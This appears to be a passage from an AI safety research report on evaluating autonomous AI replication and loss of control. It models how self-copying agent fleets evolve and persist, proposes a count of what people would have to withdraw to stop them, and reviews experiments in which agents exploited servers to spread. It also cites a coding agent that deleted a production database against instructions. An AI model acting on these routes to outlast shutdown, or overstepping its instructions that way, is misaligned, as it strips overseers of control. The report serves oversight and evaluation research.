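An evaluator with a population of agents in a sandbox could measure how much each generation changes, whether its descendants inherit the changes, and whether the changes affect survival.

To detect changes, the evaluator could compare each new instruction file with its parent's and with the original. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes scoring drift as one minus the similarity between an agent's memory and an accurate record. But a similarity score can miss the loss of a single word such as "not", so behavioural tests are also needed. To test inheritance, the evaluator could change one copy's instructions and see whether its descendants still behave differently several generations later. To test whether the change affects survival, the evaluator could start otherwise identical copies with and without it and count the working descendants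 of each.

An equation that George Price published in 1970 combines these measurements. If $z$ is a trait, $w$ the number of new copies that each copy leaves, and $\Delta z$ the average change in the trait from parent to offspring, the average trait changes in one generation by

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}.$$

The first term is the effect of selection and the second is the effect of changes in copying.

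Suppose half of a fleet of agents on rented servers have an instruction to keep a week's rent in reserve. Agents with the instruction leave an average of 1.5 new copies each before they stop, compared with 0.5 for agents without it. Selection alone would raise the share with the instruction from 50% to 75%. If rewriting removes the instruction from 40% of the copies that should inherit it, the share falls by 30 points, to 45%. The instruction triples the number of copies an agent leaves, but an evaluator who saw only the fall from 50% to 45% might conclude that it was harmful.

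If these rates continued, the share would settle at 40%. The instruction would disappear only if rewriting dropped it more than two-thirds of the time, which is Eigen's threshold for $\sigma = 3$.

### Does adaptation require evolution?

The adaptation in autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) does not require Darwinian evolution. The 2023 report that defined ARA examined whether an agent could notice that a strategy had failed and try another, which a single agent can do without copying itself. An evaluator can test this by closing a marketplace or changing a sign-up form during a run and seeing whether the agent recovers.

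Solving problems individually is also likely to be faster than evolution. A capable agent might deal with a new form in minutes, while a population has to wait for some copies to fail and others to multiply. Still, agents could evolve faster than the comparison with animals suggests, because a language model can rewrite a whole set of instructions at once. In the market that charged for tokens, about 50 new agents replaced bankrupt ones in each run, so the population turned over roughly two and a half times. Among rented-server agents that last 30 days on average, the same turnover would take about 75 days. Selection would probably be weaker outside the experiment, because nobody would be choosing parents from the five most profitable agents.

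A fleet of exact copies can therefore adapt, but its members are likely to share the same weaknesses. If none can solve a problem, making more may not help, and a defence that works against one may work against all. Variation makes it more likely that some copies will succeed, and inheritance lets their descendants keep the advantage. Evaluators should test for evolution when agents can rewrite the instructions they pass on, and repeat the test after many generations, because later copies may behave differently from the agent that passed the original evaluation.

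## When human intervention can no longer stop the process

A fleet of agents that covers its own costs, grows and adapts may still be easy to stop. Whether people can stop a process depends both on the process and on what they notice, have the authority to do and are willing to give up.

### What the official definitions would have an observer check

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the International AI Safety Report's current definition of loss of control, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets a lower bar, covering risks "from humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

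| | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| What is out of control | One or more AI systems | A model |
| Whose control matters | Anyone's | That of "humans", without specifying which |
| How much loss is enough | Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | Control is no longer reliable |
| What an observer would check | Whether anyone can still stop the system, and at what cost | How often instructions, modifications and shutdown orders work |

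In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out that AI systems may already meet the EU definition of loss of control. They cite a coding agent that wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions not to change anything. The user could not reliably direct the agent, but regaining control was simple.

Stix and colleagues compared the code with the International Report's 2025 wording, which required "no clear path to regaining control". They found it unclear whether the 2025 wording covered cases where people could regain control at great expense. The report's 2026 wording clearly covers them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older phrase but explicitly includes people passively giving up control.

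An evaluator can measure whether shutdown works "reliably", but establishing high reliability takes many trials. If 20 shutdown orders out of 20 succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same 95% confidence that fewer than one order in a thousand fails would take about 3,000 successes in a row. Developers would probably run those trials on their own servers, where shutdown is easiest.

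The two definitions also differ over published weights. No developer can shut down every copy of a published model, so on a literal reading of the code, people have already lost some control over such a model. The International Report's "anyone" includes the owner of the machine running each copy, who can usually switch that copy off.

Neither definition sets a time limit. Elsewhere, the code lists speed and difficulty of reversal among the features that can worsen any systemic risk, but it sets no threshold for speed.

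### From noticing to recovery

People can't deliberately stop a process they haven't noticed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually, so there may be no obvious moment to raise the alarm. Delay matters most when a process is growing. If nothing limited its growth, the rented-server fleet that doubles every 42 days would reach about 20 times its starting size after 180 days. If its running costs were $35 a day instead of $40, it would reach about 1,800 times its starting size over the same period.

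The people who notice that a process is out of control may not have the power to stop it. The AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, gained new enforcement powers in August 2026. According to the European Commission, the office can fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover, or request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers could stop an agent that relies on a hosted model, but they would have much less effect on an agent running its own copy of published weights.

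Legal procedures can also be slow. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office may hold a structured dialogue with a provider before requesting measures. If the provider offers commitments that address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. This is a reasonable way to deal with a company that has neglected an obligation, but a fleet of agents could grow considerably in the meantime. OpenAI aims to act much faster, pausing the most worrying activity within about an hour of detecting it, but this target applies only to its own systems.

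Gruetzemacher recommends preparing responses in advance. For accidents, in which the danger ends once people disconnect the systems involved, Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading after a sharp fall. For an AI system that actively resists, the paper proposes increasingly severe measures. Officials would authorise each one deliberately and keep it in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

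The paper also sorts responses into three classes by how much disruption they cause. Class 0 disrupts at most one data centre. Class 1 restricts critical infrastructure, for example by closing parts of a network. Class 2 shuts down infrastructure on a large scale, including power, and could harm billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water. Gruetzemacher expects disruption to rise sharply once a response has to go beyond one data centre, because a process that has spread that far has probably spread much further.

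In Class 2, officials would need to act quickly, but they would also need very strong evidence before ordering such a shutdown. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that they may be unable to get that evidence quickly. So even if a shutdown is technically possible, the people with the authority to order it may not know enough to do so.

A process can also recover after an intervention. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which cuts off the infrastructure a system needs, from neutralisation, which removes the threat itself. If people restore the infrastructure without neutralising the threat, the danger may return. An observer would therefore have to keep watching after services resumed.

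Stix and colleagues include this difficulty in a measure they call persistence, which they plot against severity. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of which were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. However, they used the same damage estimate for both measures, so each scenario has the same persistence and severity scores, and their chart cannot show a process that does little harm but is very hard to stop. They classify events that cause less than about $1.4 billion in damage as "deviation", a category that could include a fleet of agents that nobody managed to remove.

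### Counting what people would have to withdraw

Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure on which an out-of-control AI system would depend: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. An analyst could draw up a more specific list for a particular process and work out how many items people would have to withdraw to end it. Autocatalytic sets (RAF sets) offer a way to define this number exactly. The withdrawal count defined below is new to this report, and nobody has tested it on a real system.

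Let $F$ be the food set and $H$ the items in it that people hold and could withdraw. The withdrawal count, $D$, is the size of the smallest group of human-held items whose removal leaves no RAF set:

$$D = \min\{\,|W| : W \subseteq H \text{ and } F \setminus W \text{ supports no RAF set}\,\}.$$

If a RAF set remains even after people withdraw everything in $H$, then $D$ is infinite.

In the original three-reaction network for the rented-server agent, withdrawing the hosting account $k$ leaves no RAF set, so $D$ is 1. Now suppose that some people like the agent and lend it hardware, $h$. This adds a fourth reaction, in which the running agent $a$ turns the hardware into server time $s$:

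$$r_4:\ h \xrightarrow{\,a\,} s$$

The agent no longer needs money or an account to get server time. The table shows the effect of withdrawing different items.

| Items withdrawn | Largest RAF set left |
|---|---|
| Account $k$ | $r_1, r_3, r_4$ |
| Task offers $t$, rentable servers $e$ and account $k$ | $r_3, r_4$ |
| Lent hardware $h$ | $r_1, r_2, r_3$ |
| Lent hardware $h$ and account $k$ | None |
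| Weights $w$ | None |

Withdrawing the weights $w$ would be enough to stop the process, because every new copy of the agent needs them. But once the weights are public, nobody can recall them, so $w$ is not in $H$. People then have to withdraw both $h$ and one of $t$, $e$ or $k$. Publishing the weights therefore raises $D$ from 1 to 2 without changing what the agent can do.

The network has two routes to a new running agent. One needs $t$, $e$, $k$ and $w$, while the other needs only $h$ and $w$. To end the process, people have to withdraw at least one item from each route. Choosing the fewest items that do this is a hitting set problem, which can be slow to solve for large networks. Here, the four human-held items give only 16 combinations to check.

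The count $D$ can be too low if the analyst overlooks a route, or too high if the analyst overlooks an input that all the routes share, such as electricity. Adding electricity to the network brings $D$ back to 1, but a low count means little if stopping the process would require blacking out a region.

Withdrawing one group can also cause much more disruption than withdrawing another of the same size. Withdrawing $h$ and $k$ means taking back the lent hardware and closing one account, while replacing $k$ with $e$ means ending server rental for everyone instead of closing the account. An analyst could estimate the disruption from withdrawing each item and look for the group with the lowest total instead of the smallest group. But the people who face the disruption may not be the people whom the agent harms, and they may refuse even if the total looks reasonable.

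The number of people who have to agree matters too. If 500 people each lent the agent a machine and the analyst listed every machine separately, $D$ would be 501. A government with authority over all the lenders and the hosting company could make the same withdrawals with one decision. The lenders could switch off their machines at any time, but they lent them because they wanted the agent to run.

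The count, like the RAF definition it builds on, does not account for time. Suppose the lenders take back their hardware and customers stop offering work, but the agent has saved 30 days' rent. If the customers return after two weeks, the agent is still running and can carry on. If they stay away until the last copy has stopped, the process cannot restart unless somebody installs the public weights again.

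### Could people shut down roughly human-level agents?

In an online forum debate that began in May 2024, AI safety researchers and others disagreed about whether people could remove such agents once the agents were outside their developer's control. Segerie (2024) argued in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that an agent able to support itself, copy itself and fully adapt would be past the point of no return, and that its weights would already be public. Segerie added that shutting down the internet would disrupt cities' food supply, and that even then a single surviving copy could spread again.

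Segerie thought the number of agents would probably level off, leaving something like an endemic virus. People might be able to stop early versions that could adapt only partly, if those versions caused enough disruption. Segerie put the chance of an irreversible process and gradual loss of control at 60% if agents could fully adapt and resist shutdown.

In the main reply to Segerie, a commenter considered this threat overrated for models at or slightly above human level. Such agents would have to operate at the fringes of society while people tried to find them and shut them down. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the models at leading laboratories, with far less computing power. If they grew large enough to spend large sums of money, they would also have to deceive law enforcement. The commenter thought superintelligent systems could manage all this, but was more worried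 about the millions of models that people would deliberately deploy, some for sensitive work.

Others in the discussion defended a narrower claim than Segerie's. One thought that governments could keep roughly human-level agents away from most of the world's AI chips but might fail to remove them all, even with a concerted effort. This participant did not claim that the remaining agents could take over or cause great damage. Another doubted that people would respond so forcefully, and put the chance that humanity would hunt down and stop every autonomous AI at about 60%.

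Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as stopping the process. A few hundred agents that nobody could eliminate would fit both Segerie's comparison with an endemic virus and the sceptic's description of systems confined to the fringes. People have this kind of partial control over influenza. Whether partial control would be enough for AI agents depends on how much harm a small population could do and whether it could start growing again.

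Evidence since 2024 supports each side on different points. Open models have copied themselves through several machines without help. But the longest chains of copies grew on a network where nothing removed them, and none of the agents in the OpenLife experiment earned enough to support itself. The October 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* found loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, but still recommended monitoring the abilities that could contribute to them, particularly as models become more autonomous.

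Even a small population of agents outside anyone's control could matter if governments wanted to slow AI development, because the agents would not comply with a pause. One participant in the debate thought they might make a serious attempt at a slowdown noticeably less likely to succeed. The sceptic replied that governments able to coordinate a slowdown could also coordinate to restrict the agents. That is plausible for large groups of agents, which need a lot of hardware, but less so for a small group that remained.

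### Processes that people keep going

An agent has less need to resist shutdown if people profit from keeping it running. One commenter on Segerie's post predicted that companies would reach this point before independent agents did. In this scenario, a company sells AI services, uses the profits to rent more servers, lets the AI learn from its results and eventually has it launch copies of itself. Managers can still shut down any copy that malfunctions, but they have little reason to shut down the rest.

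The commenter expected such companies to leave little opportunity for independent agents, because competition would push the price of AI services towards the cost of the computing power they use. For example, if competition cut the rented-server agent's income from $50 to $40 a day, the agent could still pay its rent but could never afford a copy of itself.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a larger version of this process in 2021 and called it the "production web". In his story, companies automate their management and then most of their other work. The most automated companies outcompete the rest and trade increasingly with one another. People benefit at first, but by the time they agree that the companies are harming them, the companies control so much of what people need that nobody can stop them.

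Critch argues that such an outcome need not depend on any particular company or AI system. If one company withdraws, a competitor takes over its customers. The production web is like an autocatalytic economy in which most roles have substitutes, so its withdrawal count would be high even if every participant could leave freely.

An example shows why they might not leave. Suppose each of 100 companies makes $1 million a year from its agents, and together the agents cause each company $2 million in harm. If all the companies stopped, each would be $1 million better off. But a company that stopped alone would lose $1 million in profit and avoid only $20,000 of harm, so each has a reason to continue.

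The example also supports an objection to Critch's story. A law or binding agreement could solve the companies' problem, as regulation does for some kinds of pollution. Owners could also tell their AI systems to warn them about long-term harm, and systems that served them faithfully would presumably do so. The story therefore requires competition and also that governments fail or that AI systems do not serve their owners well. Critch's supporters can reply that governments often act late, particularly when the companies can move to another country.

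*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how people might lose the ability to make such laws. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, strikes and other refusals to cooperate become less effective. Companies and governments then have less reason to respond to what people want, and their growing influence over politics and culture can weaken people's position further. Human labour drops off the list of inputs in the withdrawal count, so people have less to withdraw even if no AI system ever resists them.

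People could still keep control through votes and property rights, which do not depend on having a job. A slow process also gives them time to respond, and AI could help them understand it and organise. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same pressures act on the institutions protecting those rights. Their claim is hard to test in advance because it concerns how governments would behave in an economy that has never existed. Gruetzemacher treats over-dependence on AI as a form of accidental loss of control and calls its gradual version "slow capture". Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because it was too uncertain.

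Processes like these make it less clear what "self-sustaining" means. An analyst can treat an AI company's staff as part of its environment, in which case the company depends on outside help. The analyst can also count the staff as part of the process, since its income pays their wages, but then any profitable company, such as a bakery, is self-sustaining.

The term "self-sustaining" still marks a real difference. Andon Labs' AI-run shop in San Francisco loses money and will close if its sponsor stops paying, whereas a profitable shop can continue without a sponsor. But once a process includes people, calling it self-sustaining does not distinguish it from an ordinary business or show that it is dangerous. A more informative test is whether the process would continue if any one of those people left, and whether it would continue if they all did. A large bakery would probably survive the loss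 of one baker but not of its whole staff, whereas the companies in Critch's story might eventually survive both.

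## Rewriting a replication threshold with these criteria

Under a typical replication threshold, a developer adds safeguards once an agent succeeds at most of a set of replication tasks. The evaluator's main result is a percentage. To show whether the agent's copies could keep going, and whether people could stop them, the evaluator would have to complete a longer statement:

> Given [supplies], the agent's copies completed [number] generations without help and earned [ratio] times their running costs. When [number] agents were tested together and [share] of copies were lost every [period], the reproduction number was [R]. People would have to withdraw [items] to end the process.

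For the rented-server agent, with a few more invented figures, the result might be:

> The agent's copies had access to task offers, servers for rent, a stored file of weights and a verified hosting account. They completed three generations without help and earned 1.25 times their running costs. The reproduction number was 1.5, with 20 agents tested together and copies lasting 30 days on average. People would have to withdraw the hosting account to end the process.

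The last sentence is about control, and the rest is about whether the process sustains itself. A developer could set a separate rule for each. The rule for self-sustaining processes might apply once copies complete at least two generations, cover their costs and have an $R$ of at least 1 at a realistic loss rate. Two generations are needed because a single copy may work without being able to replicate. The rule for control might apply if people could not withdraw the listed items in time, or would not accept the consequences of doing so.

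The rented-server agent would meet the first rule but not the second. Its developer could therefore focus on keeping it easy to stop, for example by making sure the hosting company could identify its account. An agent that met both rules would need much stronger precautions before release.

### Filling in the statement from a published experiment

The table applies the statement to the experiment in which Air and colleagues started one agent and let its copies spread across rented machines on three continents.

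| Part of the statement | Result |
|---|---|
| Supplies | Servers with suitable chips and one simple weakness each, the address of the next target, the agent's software and an instruction |
| Generations without help | Three, in a single run |
| Break-even ratio | Not measured, because the researchers paid for the machines |
| Agents tested together | One chain, with each copy starting the next |
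| Reproduction number | Not measured, because nothing removed the copies |
| What people could withdraw | The servers, but not the weights, which are public |

Air and colleagues put the rent for a suitable chip at $1 to $2 an hour. A copy would therefore have to earn $24 to $48 a day to cover its rent, and the experiment did not test whether a copy could earn anything.

### From a success rate to a tolerable loss rate

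The experiment leaves $R$ blank, but a success rate is enough to work out how many losses a population could withstand. In the version of Crawley and Tanaka's model without collaboration, a population grows if

$$\kappa q > \mu,$$

where $q$ is the success rate, $\kappa$ the copies added per success and $\mu$ the share of copies lost per attempt. If each success adds one copy, the highest loss rate the population can withstand is simply its success rate.

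This assumes that copies finish their attempts even if they are about to be lost. If lost copies never finish, only a share $1 - \mu$ of them remain to make new ones, and growth requires

$$(1-\mu)(1+q) > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad \mu < \frac{q}{1+q}.$$

The table applies both versions to success rates from Air and colleagues' main tests, leaving out runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Successful attempts | Tolerable loss if all copies finish | Tolerable loss if lost copies never finish |
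|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 81% | 45% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 33% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, third step of the chain | 6 of 94 (6%) | 6% | 6% |

With a success rate of 81%, for example, 100 copies could lose 45 during an attempt and still return to 100, because the other 55 would make about 45 new ones. The success rates are also uncertain because the samples are small. The true rate could be from about 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6, and from 3% to 13% for the third step of the Qwen chain.

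The figure for Opus 4.6 needs a further correction. Opus installed Qwen3.5-122B rather than itself, so its success rate would not pass to the next generation. Suppose one Opus agent keeps making attempts and adds 0.81 Qwen copies each time, on average. Each Qwen copy succeeds in 6% of its own attempts, and people remove 10% of the Qwen copies in the time an attempt takes. The Qwen copies have an $R$ of only 0.6, but their number $N$ settles where gains equal losses:

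$$0.81 + 0.06N = 0.10N, \quad \text{so} \quad N \approx 20.$$

About 20 copies would remain for as long as the Opus agent continued. If Anthropic closed its account, they would dwindle away.

Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, proves a more general version of this result. Unauthorised copies can increase without limit even if each leaves fewer than one successor on average, as long as a growing population of authorised agents keeps producing them. Cadotte therefore recommends limiting the rate at which new unauthorised copies appear, as well as how well they reproduce. An evaluator should list any such outside source of copies among the supplies.

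### Why the success rates do not apply to the open internet

Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intrusion. A copy that lasted that long and made one attempt an hour, roughly the pace in their tests, would make 240 attempts. Even at a 6% success rate, it would produce about 14 new copies, far more than the one needed to replace itself.

But that success rate comes from deliberately easy targets with no defences. Each server ran a web application that contained the login details for the whole machine. Real applications rarely contain these, so an attacker who broke into one would usually need further steps to take over the server.

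Opus 4.6 gained full control of the target in 35 of 36 runs and then installed a working copy in 29 of those 35. The first success rate is more likely than the second to be lower outside the laboratory. Suppose an agent gained control of only one machine in 500 but still installed a copy on 83% of the machines it controlled. Its 240 attempts would then produce 0.4 copies on average, too few to replace it. However, an agent that gave up quickly on unsuitable machines would spend less time per attempt and could make many more attempts.

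Loss rates would probably differ too, because a failed break-in on a defended network can alert its owner. An evaluator therefore cannot combine a success rate from an undefended network with a loss rate from a defended one.

Today's agents could also succeed more often than the published rates. Air and colleagues used general-purpose software and did not train any model for the task, and developers have since released stronger models.

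This problem affects most of the research on loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* examined 19 studies and found none whose results would clearly hold outside the experiment. It rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative", its lowest grade, because the only two studies of it had conflicting results. The review covers systems up to mid-2025, before the chain experiments. It also suggests that researchers may never be able to run fully realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities responsibly.

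### Existing proposals

Tests of a small group can miss a critical population, so Crawley and Tanaka want ecological red teaming to measure three things: how the success rate changes with group size, how many new agents a success can support, and how quickly people shut down unauthorised agents. A developer could estimate the critical population from these measurements.

Under population pacing, developers would keep their deployments below that estimate. They would repeat the measurements for every new generation of models, since more capable agents need a smaller group to start growing. They would also share the results with outside overseers. This could work for agents that a company runs itself, but it would not limit how many copies of a published model other people run.

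Cadotte's results suggest two further tests. An evaluator should test different kinds of agent together as well as separately, because two kinds that would each die out alone can grow together if each helps the other reproduce. The evaluator should also test switching between settings, which can cause growth too. Suppose a company's daytime settings let each agent on an office computer start two agents in the cloud, while agents in the cloud cannot copy themselves. The night-time settings allow only the reverse. If every agent stops after one period, either setting alone ends the population within two periods. If the settings alternate, one office agent becomes two cloud agents, then four office agents, and the number keeps doubling. Measuring $R$ separately under each setting would miss this growth.

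*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes thresholds for a different danger, the automation of AI research. The thresholds were developed at a two-day workshop with 20 participants. A company reaches the first when giving up AI agents would reduce its research output more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. It reaches the second when agents can rapidly improve AI systems enough that those systems could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

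The second definition is a useful model for replication because it limits what the agents may use. They must be able to make the improvement quickly, for example within a year, with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training and help from no more than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. A replication threshold could similarly limit money, hardware and human help.

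Clymer and colleagues also suggest indicators for developers to track:

- how much code agents write by themselves
- whether agents can do tasks that take human researchers weeks
- how much agents help employees in controlled trials
- how quickly scores on tests of dangerous abilities are rising

But they give no specific metric for the second threshold, because they think forecasting rapid improvement requires varied evidence that is hard to specify in advance. They describe both thresholds as tools for communication rather than triggers for action. The rewritten replication statement could also begin as a communication tool. Evaluators could publish it alongside their usual scores for a few years before anyone decided what value of $R$ should require a response.

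### Unknown loss rates

Estimating $R$ may require guessing how quickly people would remove agents outside the laboratory. An evaluator can avoid much of this guesswork by reporting the loss rate at which growth would stop.

In the *AgentWorm* study of harmful content spreading between agents, Zhang and colleagues calculated an $R$ of 21 to 32, assuming that owners clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle. If owners clean up 50% instead, $R$ falls to between 1.6 and 2.4. By the same formula, the content would die out if owners cleaned up more than 67% to 81% per cycle, depending on the model. A security team could compare that range with its own records without accepting either assumed rate.

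Even a low rate of hardware loss can be too high for a population of copies to sustain itself. In Anthropic's experiment with Android TV boxes, one copy of a model ran across 15 boxes, and 华尔街见闻 reports that each box handled two of the model's layers. Suppose owners unplug 1% of boxes a day and losing any one box stops the copy. At the estimated 71 to 150 hours per installation, 36% to 61% of copies would stop before they finished making another, and the population could lose at most half without shrinking. Software that automatically replaced missing boxes would make the copies more durable.

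Evaluators could also start to measure real loss rates by placing harmless agents among a hosting company's customers, with the company's permission, and timing how long its staff took to find them. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) list 12 traces that could reveal AI systems operating outside human control, based partly on interviews with 14 experts. They consider replication across servers a valuable sign but hard to detect from public information. Detection would be much easier if regulators had access to companies' private data.

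Bollinger and colleagues have more confidence in monitoring traffic to the companies that host models. An agent running its own weights would send no such traffic, so evaluators would need a separate loss rate for each kind of agent. None of these methods has a confirmed case to be tested on.

Measured loss rates would also go out of date as defenders adopted better tools. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* that, during the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face contained the attack with GLM-5.2, the model that later directed Anthropic's replication trials.

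### Cost and danger

Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that testing large populations on hard tasks is expensive. In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, and the model predicts about 14% for 64 agents. An evaluator would need roughly 920 attempts with each population size to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, or about 74,000 agent-attempts in total. If each took an hour on a chip costing $1 to $2 an hour, they would cost about $74,000 to $147,000. A leading developer could easily afford that, but larger models and groups of thousands would cost far more.

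The tests could also be dangerous, because an evaluator would create the kind of population the threshold is meant to prevent. Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend controlled environments. Evaluators could use a sealed network, as the researchers who built the adaptive worm did, and increase the group size only after a smaller group had stayed contained. They could also measure how collaboration affects single steps, such as installing a model, without letting the agents complete the whole process. Both precautions make the results less realistic, so some uncertainty about $R$ would remain however much an evaluator spent.

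### Earlier warning

A simple capability threshold is useful because an agent may reach it long before any population can sustain itself. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls early detection essential because autonomous replication may be especially hard to reverse. According to Air and colleagues, AISI's measure of replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, although the institute saw no model try to replicate spontaneously. An evaluator who waited for evidence of growth would have missed the warning from this increase.

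This is a good reason to keep capability tests and use them to decide when to begin more expensive tests. A developer could start measuring generations, income and losses once an agent completed, say, a quarter of the replication tasks. This threshold would need a wide margin because success rates can jump from one model version to the next, as they did in Air and colleagues' tests.

But a capability threshold does not always give the earlier warning. If Crawley and Tanaka are right about collaboration, a developer could test one agent, find it well short of the threshold, and then deploy enough copies for the population to grow. A simple program with a steady income could also keep itself going while failing most of the tasks. For these cases, the developer would need a second trigger based on how many agents it planned to run and how much money and which accounts they would have.
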